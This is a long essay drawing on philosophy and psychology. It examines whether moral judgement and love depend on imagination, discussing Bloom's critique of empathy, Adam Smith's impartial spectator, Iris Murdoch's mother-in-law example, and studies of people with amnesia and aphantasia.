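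In a later study, *The Altruism Prioritization Engine* (Wang, 2025), 111 Chinese children aged 10 to 12 played games that involved dividing resources, after some of them had been led to feel concern for a particular person. These children shared more with that person than the others did, and were more willing to accept a smaller share for themselves. But the only loser in such games is the child who gives something up, whereas the participants who helped Sheri did so at the expense of other sick children. Urbanska and colleagues (2019) found that empathy with the victims of an inequality can make people see it as more unfair, because they come to share the victims' anger. So imagining one person's situation can draw attention to an injustice as well as cause one. Which of these happens may depend on whether that person is the one being wronged.

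### Bloom's spotlight and Smith's spectator

The psychologist Paul Bloom (2016), in *Against Empathy*, draws a general lesson from Sheri's case. He uses "empathy" for what Smith called sympathy, putting yourself in other people's shoes and feeling what they feel. He compares it to a spotlight that makes us kinder to whoever is in the light, but we tend to point it at people who are attractive or similar to us, and it is insensitive to numbers. Suppose a little girl dies after a vaccination. Everyone can feel for her parents, but nobody can feel for a statistic about children who would have died without the programme, so the authorities may stop it even if it was saving many children.

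Bloom also argues that empathy can make people more violent. He and his colleagues told participants about an invented atrocity, in which kidnappers in Egypt or Kenya had tortured and killed journalists, and asked how the American government should respond. The more empathic participants favoured harsher retaliation. Bloom instead recommends compassion, which is caring about people and wanting to help them without feeling their pain.

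Sheri's case supports Bloom's recommendation of "rational compassion" less well than he thinks. In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), Batson defines empathic concern as emotion felt for someone in need, such as "sympathy, compassion, tenderness". His instructions are meant to produce that emotion, so the participants who moved Sheri up the list may well have been acting out of compassion. If so, compassion is also a spotlight when we direct it at one child, and "rational compassion" has to rely mostly on reason to correct for that. The American Scholar's review similarly complains that Bloom tends to label any action he finds reasonable "compassionate".

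Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, tested Bloom's view on people who do an unusual amount for strangers. They compared 65 people who, like Roush, had given an organ to a stranger with 119 effective altruists, who use evidence to decide where their donations will do the most good, and 176 members of the general public. The organ donors scored higher than the public on most measures of empathy, and the effective altruists scored higher on several measures of reasoning. When asked to divide money between effective and ineffective charities, both groups chose the effective ones more often than the public did. Within the groups, people with more empathy tended to give more impartially or effectively on several measures, even after the researchers controlled for reasoning ability.

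If empathy always narrowed people's concern, we would expect the opposite. But these are correlations, so they don't show that empathy makes anyone impartial. Law and colleagues' final measure of empathy is also a problem, because it combines questionnaires about concern for others, awareness of one's own emotions and psychopathic traits, none of which measures how well a person imagines being someone else. The study therefore supports the view that warm-hearted people can be impartial, which Bloom could accept, but provides little evidence about whether imagining oneself in another's place helps.

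Smith anticipated the difficulty about numbers. He imagines an earthquake swallowing up the whole of China. A humane man in Europe would be sorry to hear of it and would then sleep soundly, though he would lie awake all night if he expected to lose his little finger in the morning. Yet the same man would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing all those people to save his finger. Smith thinks reason and conscience restrain the man, and that they are much stronger than sympathy. He explains them as the habit of seeing ourselves as the impartial spectator would, as only one person among many.

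The man with the elderly mother needs the same correction. He has pictured her at the bus stop in some detail, but he has not pictured anyone crossing the road outside the school. The spectator would give weight to both her and them. This is a good reply to Bloom, because it corrects a narrow use of imagination by extending it to the people left out. The reply works less well as the number of people grows. Nobody can imagine being in the place of everyone in China, or even of every child on a long waiting list, so at some point the spectator has to count people instead of imagining them. He then relies mostly on supposition and arithmetic, and Bloom would have no reason to object to him.

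### The torturer's imagination

The torturer who has our brother on the rack needs a good idea of what his victim feels to do his work well. He completes step 2 of Smith's argument as well as anyone, but it does not lead him to pity. Bloom likewise says that understanding other minds helps con men, seducers and torturers as well as people who want to do good. He also describes a study in which male football fans watched another man receive shocks. When they believed that he supported a rival team, their brains showed less of the response associated with sharing pain, and regions associated with pleasure became more active.

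Imagination does not seem sufficient for moral judgement or for goodness. Someone might object that the torturer does not really imagine the pain, because if he did, he would have to stop. But then "really imagining" would mean imagining and caring, and the claim that it leads to kindness would be true by definition.

The other two jobs can also serve bad ends. A burglar can rehearse his break-in, and people can conceive new evils as well as new goods. Nielsen cites Aristotle's argument that some people are slaves by nature, which gave slave owners a new justification. He also mentions Hannah Arendt's claim that the Nazis invented a new kind of crime by setting out to destroy an entire people, though he notes precedents.

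### What moral reasoning could do without

Most moral reasoning does not require conceiving new goods. Nielsen grants that much of moral life involves familiar cases and settled standards. Before Gregory, people could reason well about debts and broken promises, though almost all of them were wrong about slavery. A society in which nobody conceived a new good would keep its mistakes, so moral progress may need this kind of imagination even if a particular judgement does not. But the new idea need not come from picturing anyone's suffering. Gregory reasoned from a belief about God that his congregation already held, and Kravinsky did a calculation.

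People can also reason morally without imagining themselves in another's place, at least in any single judgement. Bloom points out that we think it wrong to throw rubbish out of a car window or cheat on our taxes, although there is no identifiable victim to empathise with. Kant's benefactor judges correctly without sympathy, and the man with the elderly mother could ask her what losing the car would mean to her. It is harder to say whether anyone could learn to make such judgements without ever having imagined themselves in another's place. Smith's example of the stranger in the street suggests that people learn from earlier sympathy, but he offers no evidence that this is the only way to learn. People who can't form mental images provide a test of part of this question.

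Rehearsing courses of action is harder to give up. To reason about whether to hide his mother's keys, the son has to consider hiding them before he does it. Even if he follows a strict rule against deceiving people, he has to see that hiding the keys would deceive her before he can apply the rule. If he acted only from good habits, he might treat her well, but he would not be reasoning about what to do. He has to suppose that he hid the keys and work out what that would mean, but he does not need the rest of what Dewey describes, such as pictures of her face when she finds the drawer empty.

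Even this requirement applies only to decisions. Suppose the mother later learns that her son did hide the keys and told her she had lost them. She can judge that he lied and that lying is wrong without supposing anything contrary to fact. If she then asked what else he could have done, she would need to imagine an alternative, but she would already have made a moral judgement.

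## Iris Murdoch's mother-in-law: imagination in love

A woman can judge correctly that she owes a stranger help while knowing almost nothing about him, but it would be odd to say that she loved him. Love may need imagination more than moral judgment does, because love is for a particular person. Iris Murdoch (1919–1999), an Irish-born British philosopher and the author of 26 novels, thought that to love someone is to use imagination to see her as she really is. Her best-known example is a mother who dislikes her son's wife.

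### M and D

The example comes from *The Idea of Perfection*, which Murdoch gave as a lecture in 1962 and published in The Yale Review in 1964. She calls the mother M and the daughter-in-law D. M thinks D good-hearted but unpolished, too familiar, sometimes rude, and tiresomely juvenile. M dislikes D's accent and clothes, and feels her son has married beneath him. But M has very correct manners, so she behaves beautifully to D and never lets her opinion show.

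M could have gone on thinking this for the rest of her life. Instead she admits to herself that she is old-fashioned, perhaps snobbish and certainly jealous, and decides to look again. She thinks carefully about D and gradually comes to see her differently. D now seems refreshingly simple instead of vulgar, spontaneous instead of undignified, and youthful instead of juvenile. M's outward behaviour doesn't change, because it was already perfect.

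Murdoch adds that we may suppose the couple have emigrated, or that D is dead. If D were still around, a sceptic could say that D had grown up a little, or that M's new opinion showed in her voice. With D gone, any change must take place in M's mind. Murdoch needs this because she is attacking the theory that nothing in the mind matters morally unless it leads to action.

### Morality as shopping

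Murdoch found the theory in the work of the British philosopher Stuart Hampshire, and thought that many others took it for granted. On this theory, a person uses reason to survey the facts and the will to choose, and the choice shows in a change that other people can observe. Murdoch compares this to shopping. The customer examines the goods as objectively as he can and then picks something, and his private thoughts about the goods have no moral importance.

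The main argument for the theory starts from how we learn words for mental states. A child learns what "decide" means by watching people who say they have decided and then act. Nobody can show her the decision itself. If a man tells himself he has decided to leave but never does, despite having every opportunity, he hasn't decided. Public behaviour therefore determines whether something in his mind was a decision. A thought with no link to behaviour is only a daydream, and M's second thoughts about D have no such link. A defender of the theory can say at most that M would now describe D differently if she ever spoke her mind.

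Murdoch replies that this could be true even if nothing had gone on in M's mind in between. M might just have come out with a new opinion one morning. In the example, however, M has been doing something we approve of, such as resisting the pleasure of imagining D as a caricature. Novels often describe such struggles, and readers have no trouble following them.

This is an appeal to experience, and Murdoch accepts Wittgenstein's warning that being irresistibly inclined to say something doesn't make it true. The appeal is still strong, because her opponent has to hold that, since M's manners never changed, M was no better morally when she was fair to D than when she despised her.

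The example is artificial, because most people's opinions show in their behaviour. Murdoch wrote elsewhere that people's moral character appears in how they speak or keep silent and in what they find funny (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch*). But she only has to establish that M's change of mind would matter even if M's behaviour never revealed it.

### Seeing that someone else is real

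Murdoch had already defined love in *The Sublime and the Good* (1959) as "the extremely difficult realisation that something other than oneself is real". M never doubted that D existed, but she had thought of D mainly as the unsuitable wife in a story about M's own family. To realise that D is real in Murdoch's sense, M has to grasp that D is a separate person whose character may be quite unlike M's idea of it.

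According to Murdoch, the two great enemies of love are social convention and neurosis. Conventional people let their society decide how they see others. Neurotic people live in a fantasy world and turn others into figures in it. M has both problems, since she is snobbish and jealous.

Murdoch calls love "an exercise of the imagination" and fantasy the enemy of true imagination. Fantasy serves the person who has it. Picturing her daughter-in-law as silly and vulgar suits M, the mother-in-law, because she can then see herself as the mother of a son who deserved better. When we use imagination, we try to reach the other person. Miles Leeson explains in *Imagination is not an escape from reality* that Murdoch thought of imagination as a way of becoming able to act in the world.

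In the broad sense of representing what is not present, fantasy is imagination too. M represents an absent D both when she enjoys the caricature and when she corrects it. The difference is that her own wishes shape the caricature, while what she knows of D constrains the correction. So Murdoch's claim does not imply that people with lively imaginations love better. A jealous husband may imagine his wife's affair in great detail and be wrong about all of it. Murdoch doesn't always use her terms consistently. In the Yale Review essay she speaks of "moral imagination" as a help to clear vision, but also says that we have to "control and curb imagination".

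Murdoch calls M's effort "attention", a word she took from Simone Weil (1909–1943), a French philosopher, political activist and Christian mystic. For Weil, attention is a kind of waiting in which a person empties herself of her own concerns so that she can receive a truth. Its ultimate object is God, but a person can also attend to other people or to a subject of study. Murdoch kept the idea that attention requires setting aside one's own concerns, but she left God out and, on most readings, made attention more active. She describes it as "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality".

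If love depends on attention, it is partly up to us. Kant held that duty can command us to help people but not to feel love for them. Murdoch disagrees, and her later example shows how she could be right. M can't decide to find D delightful, but she can decide to look again, though she may not succeed. In *Notes to Iris Murdoch* (2022), Lawrence Blum says that Murdoch regards imagination as related to attention and as largely, but not fully, under our control.

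### What M could have noticed

Attention also affects what people do because, as Murdoch writes, "I can only choose within the world I can see". Suppose D had lived nearby and had visited one day without telephoning first. If M saw her as pert, she would notice the bad manners and politely make tea. If M saw her as spontaneous, she might also notice that this was D's third visit in a month, always when M's son was away, and wonder whether D was lonely.

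M would accept in either case that she ought to be kind to a lonely relative, but she can't apply that rule to D until she notices that D might be lonely. Moral discernment is noticing what matters morally in a particular situation before applying any rule. Murdoch thinks that moral life depends mostly on discernment, because what we have and haven't noticed has usually settled the matter by the time we come to choose.

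The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three ways in which M could have failed. She might never have noticed that she needed to look again. She might have tried, and found that her resentment kept distracting her. Or she might have kept her mind on D and still seen her unfairly. Critics such as Martha Nussbaum add that Murdoch says too little about the social causes of failure. M happens to catch herself being a snob, but people absorb stereotypes about class or race without knowing it, so they won't think to correct for them.

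Someone can also see other people accurately without loving them. Julius King, a character in Murdoch's novel *A Fairly Honourable Defeat*, is very good at detecting vanity and uses this skill to manipulate and harm people. If discernment only meant noticing people's weaknesses, Julius would have more of it than most of us. But Murdoch requires the gaze to be just and loving as well as accurate, so she needs discernment to include seeing a weakness as a reason to be gentle, which Julius rarely does.

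### Is M imagining, or only perceiving better?

Murdoch's favourite words for what M does are "look", "see" and "gaze", which suggest perception. If D were still visiting, perception might be enough, because M could watch her more closely and hear the friendliness in a remark that used to sound cheeky.

With D abroad or dead, M has only her memories, so she has to represent someone who is absent. She has remembered D as vulgar all along, so as well as remembering, she has to try out another interpretation. She might use supposition, assuming that D talked too much at the wedding because she was nervous and then checking whether the rest of that day fits. She might also use perspective-taking, asking herself what it was like for D to sit through lunch with someone so extremely polite.

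M does not need mental imagery for any of this. Murdoch says one could describe the change through M's visual images, but she chooses to describe it as M replacing one set of words with another. A mother-in-law who could not picture D's face could go through the same change.

### Truer, or merely kinder?

Murdoch stipulates that M's new view is the right one. She concedes that in real life it might be very hard to tell, and that some people would say M was deluding herself. M might be moved by justice, or by an attempt to love D, but she might also be reluctant to think that her son had made a mistake. That reluctance could lead her to the same favorable description of D. So M can't conclude that her view is true just because it is kind or because she worked hard to reach it.

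D's absence strengthens the example against Hampshire, but it makes this problem worse. M can't talk to D or observe her for another year to see which view fits better. Even in her later work, Murdoch defended the idea that a moral person stands apart from the people she attends to, whereas many writers on the ethics of care stress relationships in which both sides take part. An hour's honest conversation with D might have taught M more than months of reflection. Murdoch does allow that M could get help from someone who knew D. D's sister, for example, might tell M that D always made jokes when she was frightened.

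If M has nobody to ask, she can still check whether her new view explains the incidents that embarrassed her as well as the ones she now likes to remember. She can also ask herself whether she would have accepted a less favourable conclusion about D. Susan Wolf argues that we can give loving attention to people whose faults we fully recognise. A mother who looked again at a charming son-in-law might realise that he was bullying her daughter. If looking again could only make M's opinion kinder, it would not be a way of finding out what D was like.

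A sceptic may doubt that M's change of mind about D can be right or wrong. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare held that a word like "rude" combines a description with a separate evaluation. On his view, M could agree with her earlier self about everything D did and merely have stopped disapproving of it. Murdoch denies that the description and the evaluation can be separated, and Hilary Putnam later developed her argument.

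She seems right about some of M's words. Calling D rude is partly saying that she doesn't care how other people feel. If D was horrified whenever she learned she had hurt someone, "spontaneous" is more accurate as well as nicer. This is harder to say about "tiresomely juvenile" and "delightfully youthful", which could describe the same giggling. So M's new view may be more accurate in some respects and only kinder in others.

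### Jollimore and Velleman on love's way of seeing

Troy Jollimore argues in *Love's Vision* (2011) that love is largely a way of seeing, and that someone who looks closely and generously will notice good qualities that a detached observer misses. If so, M can't assume that her earlier, cooler view was the neutral one. But Jollimore accepts that love is partly blind, for instance to the comparable merits of other people. His argument gives M a reason to take her generous view seriously, but it doesn't show which parts of that view are true.

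David Velleman makes a stronger claim for love in *Love as a Moral Emotion* (1999). He starts from a case described by Bernard Williams, in which a man can save only one of several people in danger and saves his wife. She might hope that he did it simply because she was his wife, and not also because morality permits husbands to save their wives in such situations. Many philosophers think that love and morality conflict in spirit, because love seems to favour one person while morality seems to be impartial.

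Velleman separates love from "the likings and longings that usually go with it" and compares what remains to Kant's respect for persons. Kant's word for respect, *Achtung*, can also mean attention. Velleman quotes Murdoch on hard family decisions, such as whether to keep caring for an elderly relative who makes trouble. She writes that the love that leads to the right answer is "an exercise of justice and realism and really looking".

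On this account, M's wish that her son had married well is a longing, not part of her love for him, so if it distorts her view of D, her love is not the cause. But Velleman can defend love this way only by excluding much of what people call love. *The Amorality of Romantic Love* describes lovers like Romeo and Juliet, who idealise each other and see a value in each other that they find in nobody else. It lists Velleman among those who would dismiss this as mere infatuation. Daniel Callcut also rejects Velleman's approach, which he sees as an attempt to shape love around morality. If nothing that distorts our view of people counts as love, then love is accurate by definition, but M would still have to find out whether she was loving D or only longing to think well of her.

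Velleman and Murdoch also differ about what we see in a person when we love her. For Kant, we respect a person's rational will, which he regards as her true self and which everyone has. Murdoch complains that Kant does not ask us to respect "whole particular tangled-up historical individuals". Velleman replies that we can love a particular person as the embodiment of something universal. The example of M and D fits Murdoch's view better. M's perfect manners arguably showed respect for D as a rational being from the start, but M still had to learn what D in particular was like.

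### Loving and loving well

If love is the difficult realisation that someone else is real, many people who seem to love do not love by that definition. A ten-month-old girl cries when her father leaves the room, and only he can comfort her. When she crawls to the door he left through, she may be representing someone she can't see, which is imagination in the broadest sense. But she has no idea that he is tired or has worries of his own, and she won't begin to pretend for several months. If her attachment is love, love requires neither perspective-taking nor the secondary representation that many psychologists think pretend play involves.

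Murdoch partly answers this in the Yale Review essay. She grants that Mary's little lamb loved Mary, in the sense that it followed her to school, and that we might learn the word "love" from such a case. But she thinks our understanding of love keeps deepening, just as our image of courage at forty differs from the one we had at twenty. She may be right, but she concedes that there is a simpler kind of love to start from.

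A parent's love for a newborn is a harder case, because the parent is an adult who can reflect. A mother may love her daughter within minutes of birth, when she knows almost nothing about her as an individual. She may imagine the girl's first day at school or her wedding, but this is closer to what Murdoch calls fantasy, since the child has had no chance to contradict it.

Someone could reply that the mother is already attending to what the baby feels. Velleman mentions the psychoanalyst D. W. Winnicott, who described how a good-enough mother lets her face mirror the feelings she sees in her baby's face. This is attention to another person, but if a mother were too ill or exhausted to do it for a few weeks, we would not conclude that she had stopped loving her child.

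Other people love without reflecting much. A man with a severe learning disability might save half his biscuit for his sister every Sunday and be miserable when she doesn't come. He never examines his prejudices as M does, but it would be absurd to say that he doesn't love her. Murdoch would not say so either, since she insists that an unexamined life can be virtuous and that philosophy must do justice to "both Socrates and the virtuous peasant". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she usually describes moral vision as the result of a long struggle, but leaves room for rare people who hardly need to struggle because they are not self-absorbed.

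M herself is a counterexample. She loved her son even while jealousy made her unfair to his wife, D. She assumed that he had chosen badly and did not ask what he saw in D, but it seems more natural to say that she loved him imperfectly than that she didn't love him.

These cases suggest a distinction between loving someone and loving her well. Loving someone means, roughly, being attached to her and caring how things go for her. Loving her well also requires seeing her accurately enough that the care suits the person she is. A father who keeps paying for piano lessons long after his son has come to dread them may love him intensely, but he is not loving him well. The story of M and D supports Murdoch's view as an account of loving well, but not of all love.

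Even loving well does not always take an effort like M's. M began with a false picture of D, and she could correct it by thinking only if she supposed that D might be different. Most of us have false pictures of the people close to us, so we often need to do the same, though sometimes they tell us that we are wrong. The man with the biscuit may have no false picture of his sister, in which case he could love her well without having to look again.

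## People who cannot picture scenes: amnesia and aphantasia

The mother-in-law in Murdoch's example could have changed her mind about D without picturing D's face, but she is fictional. Some real people can picture very little. Some of them lost the ability, along with much of their memory, when illness damaged the hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain. Others have aphantasia, in some cases from birth. If picturing things were part of moral judgement and love, both should be impaired in these people.

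### The endless staircase

People with a damaged hippocampus usually remember facts about their lives, such as their address or the name of their school, but they can't recall a particular moment in any detail. In 2007 Hassabis and colleagues found that these patients had the same trouble imagining scenes that had never happened. This led to the theory that the hippocampus is responsible for scene construction, which means assembling a spatially coherent scene in the mind, whether remembered, expected or made up.

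*Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* (McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of the theory in which patients looked at pictures with something wrong in them. They noticed an elephant with butterfly ears, which requires only knowledge of elephants, but they were bad at noticing an endless staircase, which looks fine until one tries to build it in the mind. The review also describes a former London taxi driver who navigated a virtual model of the city. He did well on the main roads but got lost when the route depended on smaller streets, perhaps because he couldn't picture the turning before he reached it.

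Some researchers reject the theory and think that the hippocampus supports only memory. Even those who accept it agree that these patients have lost both memory for events and the ability to construct scenes, and it is often hard to tell which loss explains their behavior.

### Thirteen hard choices

McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, gave moral problems to five men with amnesia. An autoimmune illness had damaged their hippocampi. On average, the left hippocampus was 17% smaller and the right 12% smaller than in eleven healthy men of similar age and intelligence. Scans showed no consistent differences elsewhere in the brain.

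Each man read 50 short scenarios and answered a "Would you…?" question about each one. Some scenarios had no moral content, such as one about which way to turn a turnip harvester. The "impersonal" ones included one about whether to keep the cash from a lost wallet. In the "low-conflict" ones, the act was plainly bad and usually selfish, like leaving an injured hiker at the roadside to protect a car's leather seats. In most of the "high-conflict" ones, the choice was whether to kill one person to save several. In one, the captain of a damaged submarine can shoot a dying crewman so that the oxygen will last for everyone else.

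| Type of scenario | Number | Patients who said yes | Controls who said yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-moral | 18 | 57.8% | 61.6% |
| Impersonal | 11 | 54.5% | 59.5% |
| Low-conflict | 8 | 0% | 2.7% |
| High-conflict | 13 | 33.8% | 65.0% |

The two groups differed only on the last type. A typical patient approved about four of the 13 sacrifices, while a typical control approved more than eight. A gap this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance, even with so few people (p = 0.0001).

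Philosophers call the "yes" answers utilitarian, because they are based on achieving the best total outcome, and the "no" answers deontological, because they are based on the view that some acts are wrong whatever the outcome. Many moral philosophers would also refuse to shoot the crewman, so the patients' refusals were not errors. The patients also understood the easier cases, and none would have left the hiker. So the damage seems to have left them able to make moral judgements but changed how they settled a conflict between two serious considerations.

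McCormick and colleagues contrast their patients with people who have damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. In 2007, Koenigs and colleagues had given the same scenarios to six such people, who approved the high-conflict sacrifices 70.5% of the time. McCormick and colleagues call the two groups' approaches "strikingly opposite", but their own healthy controls approved these sacrifices 65.0% of the time, only slightly less often than the six people with prefrontal damage. The claim that prefrontal damage makes people more utilitarian depends on comparing those six with the healthy people in the Koenigs study, who approved less often.

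Other evidence suggests that people with prefrontal damage judge mostly by results. They tend to disregard intent when judging accidents or failed attempts to do harm, according to McCormick and colleagues' 2018 review. They would presumably be too lenient towards a man who poisoned a colleague's coffee if she didn't drink it.

### Could the patients not picture the survivors?

According to McCormick and colleagues, a healthy person who reads about the submarine recoils from the idea of shooting the crewman, but then she pictures the rest of the crew reaching the surface, which helps her overcome her first reaction. In their view, the patients recoil too but can't construct the second scene, so nothing counteracts the feeling and they refuse.

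The men's accounts afterwards fit this explanation. Most of the controls said they had pictured the high-conflict scenarios in more detail than the other scenarios, and most of the patients said they had not. The controls described reacting with horror at first and then thinking of the lives they would save, while the patients said they had gone by gut feeling.

The researchers also measured how well the skin conducted electricity, which rises with emotional arousal. In the high-conflict scenarios, which involved killing someone, the patients averaged 0.68 and the controls −0.01 (the scale is relative, so a negative number only means low arousal). The patients were also more aroused by the non-moral scenarios, at 0.28 against −0.26, so their arousal may not have been unrestrained horror at killing. The gap between the groups was 0.69 in the high-conflict scenarios and 0.54 in the non-moral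 ones, and the researchers found no significant sign that it depended on the type of scenario.

Thinking about turnips isn't upsetting, so most of the extra arousal must have another source. Relatives said the men had become more easily overwhelmed since their illness, and an hour of tests may be stressful for someone who knows his memory is poor. A man who is already tense might well refuse to shoot anyone, but his refusal would then have little to do with what he can picture.

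The patients also didn't need to picture the benefits to know about them, because the question stated them. It asked whether the captain would kill the crewman "to save the lives of the remaining crew members". Earlier studies had found that people with amnesia can reason about how things might have gone differently and work out what other people are thinking. If these five men were like them, they could still suppose that the crew survived and reason about what would follow. Picturing the crew's survival might have given their knowledge of the benefits more force.

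The patients' poor memory is another possible explanation. The controls developed policies as they went along, such as approving a sacrifice if the victim was dying anyway, and this requires remembering how they dealt with earlier cases. Someone who can't remember has to face each dilemma afresh and may have little to go on except how it feels, and the patients described their choices in this way. Their debriefing is also harder to trust, because they had to say what they had pictured after going through all 50 scenarios. The researchers did not separately test how well these five men could construct scenes.

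Losing mental pictures could make people more willing to approve a sacrifice, because a healthy reader might picture the gunshot more vividly than the rescue. McCormick and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They also note that people with prefrontal damage have trouble imagining scenes but approve more sacrifices. Their explanation is that these people have also lost the emotional recoil and are left counting survivors. If that is right, the difference between them and people with amnesia comes from their emotions, since both groups have trouble imagining scenes.

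The explanation is easier to believe in a more modest form, in which picturing a benefit helps people act on it when a strong feeling pulls the other way. The 2018 review describes similar results from experiments on patience. When people with hippocampal damage choose between £5 now and £15 in a week, they are no more impatient than anyone else. Healthy people become more patient if they first imagine an event such as spending $42 at a theatre in two months, but people with hippocampal damage do not. They can take into account a future they can't picture, but they don't gain the extra patience that picturing it gives others.

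### Other people with amnesia

*Moral judgment in episodic amnesia* (Craver, Keven and colleagues, 2016) did not find that amnesia makes people refuse. McCormick and colleagues thought the wording of the questions might explain the different result. Craver and colleagues had asked what was morally acceptable, which invites a detached answer, whereas McCormick and colleagues had asked "Would you…?" The patients in Craver's study also had damage outside the hippocampus.

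Verfaellie, Hunsberger and Keane (2021), in *Episodic processes in moral decisions*, tested the idea about wording by asking people with amnesia to make the same judgements in personal and abstract wording. They expected only the personal wording to cause difficulty, but the wording made no difference. With one exception, the patients were less willing than controls to approve harming someone for a greater good, and they rated the harmful acts as more emotionally intense. The study therefore replicates the main finding of McCormick and colleagues in a second group of patients, but contradicts their explanation of why Craver and colleagues failed to find it.

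Verfaellie and colleagues conclude that the processes people use to simulate events are necessary for weighing an action against its outcome. That seems too strong, because the five men in the earlier experiment approved a third of the sacrifices, and they probably gave some weight to the outcome when they did.

Damage elsewhere in the brain can also lead people to refuse. In *Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage*, van Honk, Terburg and colleagues (2022) studied five people with damage to one part of the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, who would not sacrifice one person even to save thousands. McCormick's patients had amygdalae of normal size, though the connections to the hippocampus may have changed. Oddly, the one exception in Verfaellie's study was a patient whose damage had spread to the amygdala on both sides. It may matter which part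 of the amygdala is damaged, but with so few patients it is hard to say.

*Moral reasoning, moral decision‐making, and empathy in Korsakoff's syndrome* (Oudman, van Stigt Thans and colleagues, 2020) is a larger study of people with a severe memory disorder caused by a lack of vitamin B1 and usually associated with heavy drinking. It compared 20 patients with 20 healthy people on ten dilemmas of the runaway-trolley kind and 20 everyday questions, such as whether to take the last seat on a crowded bus. The patients made much the same choices as the healthy people. On the trolley-style dilemmas, the groups probably differed by less than 20 percentage points, compared with 31 points in McCormick's study.

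But when Oudman and colleagues asked for reasons, the patients did worse. The researchers gave a reason 1 point for fear of punishment, 2 for an appeal to law or to other people's expectations, and 3 for weighing the law against what would happen to someone. The patients averaged about 0.7 points lower on the dilemmas where most people approve the sacrifice, and about 0.4 points lower on the everyday questions. Their scores were not significantly lower on the dilemmas where most people refuse.

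This result is useful because moral reasoning involves having reasons, not only reaching the usual verdict. But it doesn't show that the patients reasoned badly because they couldn't picture scenes. They also did worse on a test of planning and self-control, and nobody measured how well they could construct scenes. The patients and the healthy people reported similar levels of empathy, although with 20 people in each group the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference.

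Alcohol may also have hidden an effect of amnesia on the choices. *Alcohol Dependence Associated with Increased Utilitarian Moral Judgment* reports that people who are dependent on alcohol approve more sacrifices than others do. If amnesia made the Korsakoff patients less likely to approve sacrifices, years of drinking might have offset that effect and made their choices look normal.

McCormick and colleagues had suggested checking whether patients' answers return to normal when they can see a scenario instead of having to imagine it. Oudman and colleagues happened to present their trolley-style dilemmas as cartoons with short stories. Perhaps the drawings gave the patients the scene that other people would imagine for themselves. To find out, researchers would have to give the same patients some dilemmas with drawings and some without.

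Findings on Alzheimer's disease, which usually affects memory early, are similar. The systematic review *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases* includes a comparison of 26 people with Alzheimer's, 26 with frontotemporal dementia and 26 healthy people. All three groups knew moral norms and could make impersonal moral judgements. Only the people with frontotemporal dementia had trouble with quick, emotional judgements.

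Henry Molaison, the best-known amnesic patient, lost both hippocampi to surgery for epilepsy in 1953. The neuroscientist Suzanne Corkin, who studied him for decades, wrote that he had "high moral standards" in his personal conduct. When she asked him about his surgeon, he said he was glad that what the surgeon had learned from him had helped other people. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that he could still care about people he couldn't picture.

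### Living without a mind's eye

All these people grew up with a working hippocampus, so people who have had aphantasia from birth are a better test of whether someone can learn to judge or love without imagery. Jin, Hsu and Li (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia*, explain that researchers usually identify it with a questionnaire that asks people to rate 16 mental images from 1 (no image) to 5 (as vivid as real seeing). Most studies count anyone who scores 32 or less as aphantasic. In one survey, 3.9% of people met that standard, but only 0.8% scored 16, the score for no image on any item. So about four in five of the people who met the standard reported at least a trace of an image.

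Even people who report no imagery may have images they are unaware of. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* (Speed, Geraerds and McRae, 2025) reviews evidence on both sides. If a person imagines one of two patterns and is then shown a different one in each eye, she is more likely to see the one she imagined. This hardly happens in people with aphantasia, which suggests that they really lack the image. But when people with aphantasia simply listened to sounds, such as that of a flock of seagulls, researchers could identify the sound better than chance from activity in the primary visual cortex. In another experiment, people with aphantasia compared pairs of things from memory, such as a beaver and a fox, as accurately as other people did, though usually more slowly.

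Someone with aphantasia who makes good moral judgments may still rely on some unconscious visual process, but hardly anyone who says that morality requires imagination is referring to an unconscious process.

Researchers have studied moral judgement in aphantasics less than one might expect. Jin and colleagues list memory, imagining the future and visual search among the main research topics, but not moral judgement. There is indirect evidence, though, that aphantasics can judge well. Even on the strictest definition, about one person in 125 has no visual imagery. If all of them had trouble telling right from wrong, their families and employers would surely have noticed before psychologists named the condition in 2015.

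Testing aphantasics could also help explain why the amnesic patients refused. Aphantasics don't have amnesia, but they recall their own past and describe imagined events in less detail than other people do. If people approve the sacrifice on the submarine because they picture the survivors, aphantasics should refuse more often than other people. If aphantasics approve just as often, the patients' refusals more likely came from their memory loss or high arousal.

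Researchers have found clearer differences in feelings. Speed and colleagues report that aphantasics respond less than other people to frightening stories but respond normally to frightening pictures, presumably because a description doesn't produce an image in their minds. Sexual arousal seems to follow the same pattern. In the paper discussed below, Cui, Kong and Zhang describe an earlier study in which people with more vivid imagery became more aroused by a guided fantasy, but vividness made no difference when they watched a film.

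Sympathy may work this way too, since aphantasics say they feel less empathy when they read descriptive stories. If so, an aphantasic who reads about a famine would tend to feel less than a neighbour who can picture it, though she might be just as upset to see a hungry child. This would partly support Adam Smith's account of how we come to share other people's feelings. But she can read how many people are starving and give as much money as her neighbour. Bloom might even think she is better placed to decide where the money should go, because a well-told story about one child would be less likely to sway her.

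### Crushes that fade

In *The heart's eye*, Cui, Kong and Zhang (2025) surveyed 218 people aged 18 to 22 to test whether imagery affects romantic feeling. Those with more vivid imagery tended to have longer-lasting crushes (r ≈ 0.20) and were less likely to lose interest when the other person was out of sight. They did not develop crushes more readily (r ≈ 0.08, which could be chance). The researchers conclude that imagery sustains desire but doesn't start it.

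The idea is plausible, since someone who can picture a face whenever she likes gets regular reminders of it. But a correlation of 0.20 means vividness accounts for only about 4% of the variation in how long crushes lasted. The survey is also weak evidence about people with no imagery at all. Cui and colleagues say aphantasics were over-represented among those who lost interest within days, but there were only six of them.

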